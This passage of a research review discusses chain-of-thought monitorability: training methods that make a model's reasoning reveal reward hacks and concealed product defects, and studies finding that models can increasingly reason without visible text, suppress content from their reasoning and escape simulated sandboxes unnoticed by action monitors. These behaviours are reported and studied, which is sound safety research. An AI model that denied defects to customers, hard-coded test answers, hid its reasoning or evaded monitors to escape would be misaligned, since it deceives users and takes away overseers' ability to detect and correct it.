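A second test used a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects and to make its reasons for doing so harder to see. After training, it denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and disclosed them in 74.6%, up from 17.3%. The monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%. The model was still far less honest than before it learned to conceal defects, when it denied them in only 0.7% of conversations.

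Training a model to shorten its reasoning lowered a judge model's ratings of how complete and readable the reasoning was. The method also recovered between 24% and 56% of that loss, depending on the question set, while keeping at least 72% of the reduction in length.

### Controls for length and copying

Longer reasoning gives a monitor more text to examine, so the researchers trained other models with a reward for length alone. In the Python task, these models' chains had almost the same average length as those from the full method (233 and 237 tokens), but the monitor caught only 3.9% of hacks. Among chains of 61 to 150 tokens, the monitor caught 32.0% of hacks after training with the full method and 2.1% before it. The length reward worked about as well as the full method only in the experiment on shortened reasoning.

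Copying does not explain the gains either. After the training, 34.7% of the Python chains contained copied output, but deleting the copies lowered the share of hacks caught only from 37.4% to 35.6%. A test on science questions may explain why the model did not replace its reasoning with the answer. The bare answer scored only about 3% higher on the information measure than the original reasoning, while the original reasoning with the answer appended scored 5% higher. Training on the measure therefore gives models little reward for discarding their reasoning, but still a small reward for appending the answer.

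### Better monitoring without more influence

On three benchmarks of harmful requests, training improved the monitors' predictions of whether a model would answer unsafely but did not increase the reasoning's measured influence on that decision. This is the most important finding for identifying idle components.

To measure influence, the researchers cut the reasoning off at several points, had the model answer each time, and compared the probability of a given kind of answer with its probability after the full reasoning. They averaged the differences using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Influence rose from 0.022 to 0.135 nats in the Python task and from 0.034 to 0.094 in customer support. On the safety benchmarks it did not rise, yet one monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe answers, improved on all three:

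| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% |

The monitors had to predict the answer from unfinished reasoning, and much of the improvement seems to come from fewer misleading plans in that reasoning. Before training, 68.8% of the unfinished chains that led to safe answers on HarmBench contained a plan to comply with the harmful request. After training, 23.6% did, and the monitor's false-alarm rate fell from 54.1% to 24.0%. The changes were much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

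The reward for I(O;Z|X), which measures the reasoning text's influence on the whole output, did not change the influence measured by the truncation test, which checks only whether the answer is safe. Training may have strengthened the link between the reasoning and other features of the answer, which would raise I(O;Z|Y,X). The monitor could still have improved because the reasoning text was misleading less often.

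Better monitoring is therefore not evidence that the reasoning has begun to control refusals. The reasoning may only have become a better predictor of a decision that the model makes largely without it. The truncation test does not prove that the reasoning has no influence either. If a model refuses because of its reasoning but would also refuse without it, the test would show no effect, as in a system with a backup monitor.

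The paper also counts consequential spans, stretches of reasoning that change the probability of the model's eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. It reports that training made them more common, but the evidence is weak. On science questions, the share of chains with at least one such span rose from 37.4% to between 40.9% and 41.9% for a model with shortened reasoning, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. On ethical judgments, the share rose from 15% to 18%, or from 24% to 32% when the prompt contained a biasing cue. The chains also roughly doubled in length, which gave them more chances to contain such a span, and the spans became less frequent relative to length.

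### Restricting the route from prompt to answer

Jia and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. Their four methods all discourage the bypass from prompt to answer, and all act only during training:

- The update mask prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt when the training program calculates how to adjust the model.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation intact but stops it from strengthening the direct connection.
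- The CoT gradient lets only the reasoning positions contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that the model learns to rely on it less.

The researchers first trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned them. With all four methods, the hinted number appeared in the reasoning much more often. This count is not very reliable, because when the hint is right, a correct calculation also contains the number. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers changed the hint either in the prompt or in the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, changing it in the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With every method except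 FACT, changing it in the reasoning had about the same effect as changing it in the prompt, or a larger one.

On a code-repair task, every model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones, often by storing the expected answers in a table. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, the models' reasoning almost never revealed this. The other three methods often made the hacking visible in the reasoning but did not eliminate it. However, the main count of visible hacks includes any hack for which the reasoning contains the table's code, even if the model merely copied its program into its reasoning. Such a copy would help a monitor that reads only the reasoning, but not one that also reads the program.

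The researchers also trained a model on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints afterward. The model followed the hints about as often after training with the CoT gradient as after ordinary training. Its reasoning continued to reflect the hints after training with the CoT gradient, but did so less often after ordinary training. The two attention masks required too much compute to use on this larger model.

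These methods do not need an estimate of mutual information, so they avoid the estimator's ceiling and do not directly reward copying. But they do not discourage the model from using a private code. Even if the answer can depend on the prompt only through the reasoning, the model could still pass along a hint in wording that only it understands. The chi-squared limit addresses that danger, and Jia and colleagues note that their methods could in principle be combined with changes to the reward.

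### Models that can do without visible reasoning

All of this training assumes that models will continue to do their difficult thinking in text, an assumption that was getting weaker by late 2026. A model that can solve harder problems without writing can bypass the text on more tasks, and I(O;Z|X) may fall to zero on tasks that once required written reasoning. A model that can control its written reasoning may also write differently during a test than in use.

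Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked both abilities for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in pre-release model tests. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

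Models have also become better at controlling their visible reasoning, though from a very low starting point. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of whether models could change their reasoning on request, for example by avoiding the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded only 0.2% of the time, according to The Decoder. The AISI study found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, and the study gives no figures for how often models do this unprompted. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites a similar finding for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to.

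The training methods themselves seem to have little effect on a model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning. After adjusting for length, *Monitorability Is Trainable* found that a model followed such instructions 3.2% of the time at first, 6.1% after training to shorten its reasoning, and between 6.0% and 7.0% after training with the information reward.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied what affects a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control the reasoning it writes. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could solve more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and training on text written by other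 models could both increase control over the reasoning. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If so, developers cannot preserve monitorability just by never penalizing what a model writes, because ordinary progress also reduces it.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a decline in monitorability. As quoted in the blog post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, it says the model's reasoning contains less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" than earlier models' reasoning did. The post predicts that within a year, OpenAI will very probably no longer be able to rely on monitoring of reasoning as it does now. That is one blogger's forecast, but the measured decline is consistent with AISI's results.

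Monitoring only a model's actions is not a secure alternative. AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complex actions. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

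AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats monitorability as a property of a particular system, so a good result for one model does not carry over to its successor. Testers also need to distinguish what a model usually does from what it can do, because a model that scores well on every measure of influence when it reasons normally might still be able to hide its reasoning when it has a motive. *Monitorability Is Trainable* recommends tracking the usual tendency separately, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well its gains would survive further training or a model that adapts to evade the monitor. Its experiments used open models with at most 120 billion parameters, and none had GPT-6 Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning.
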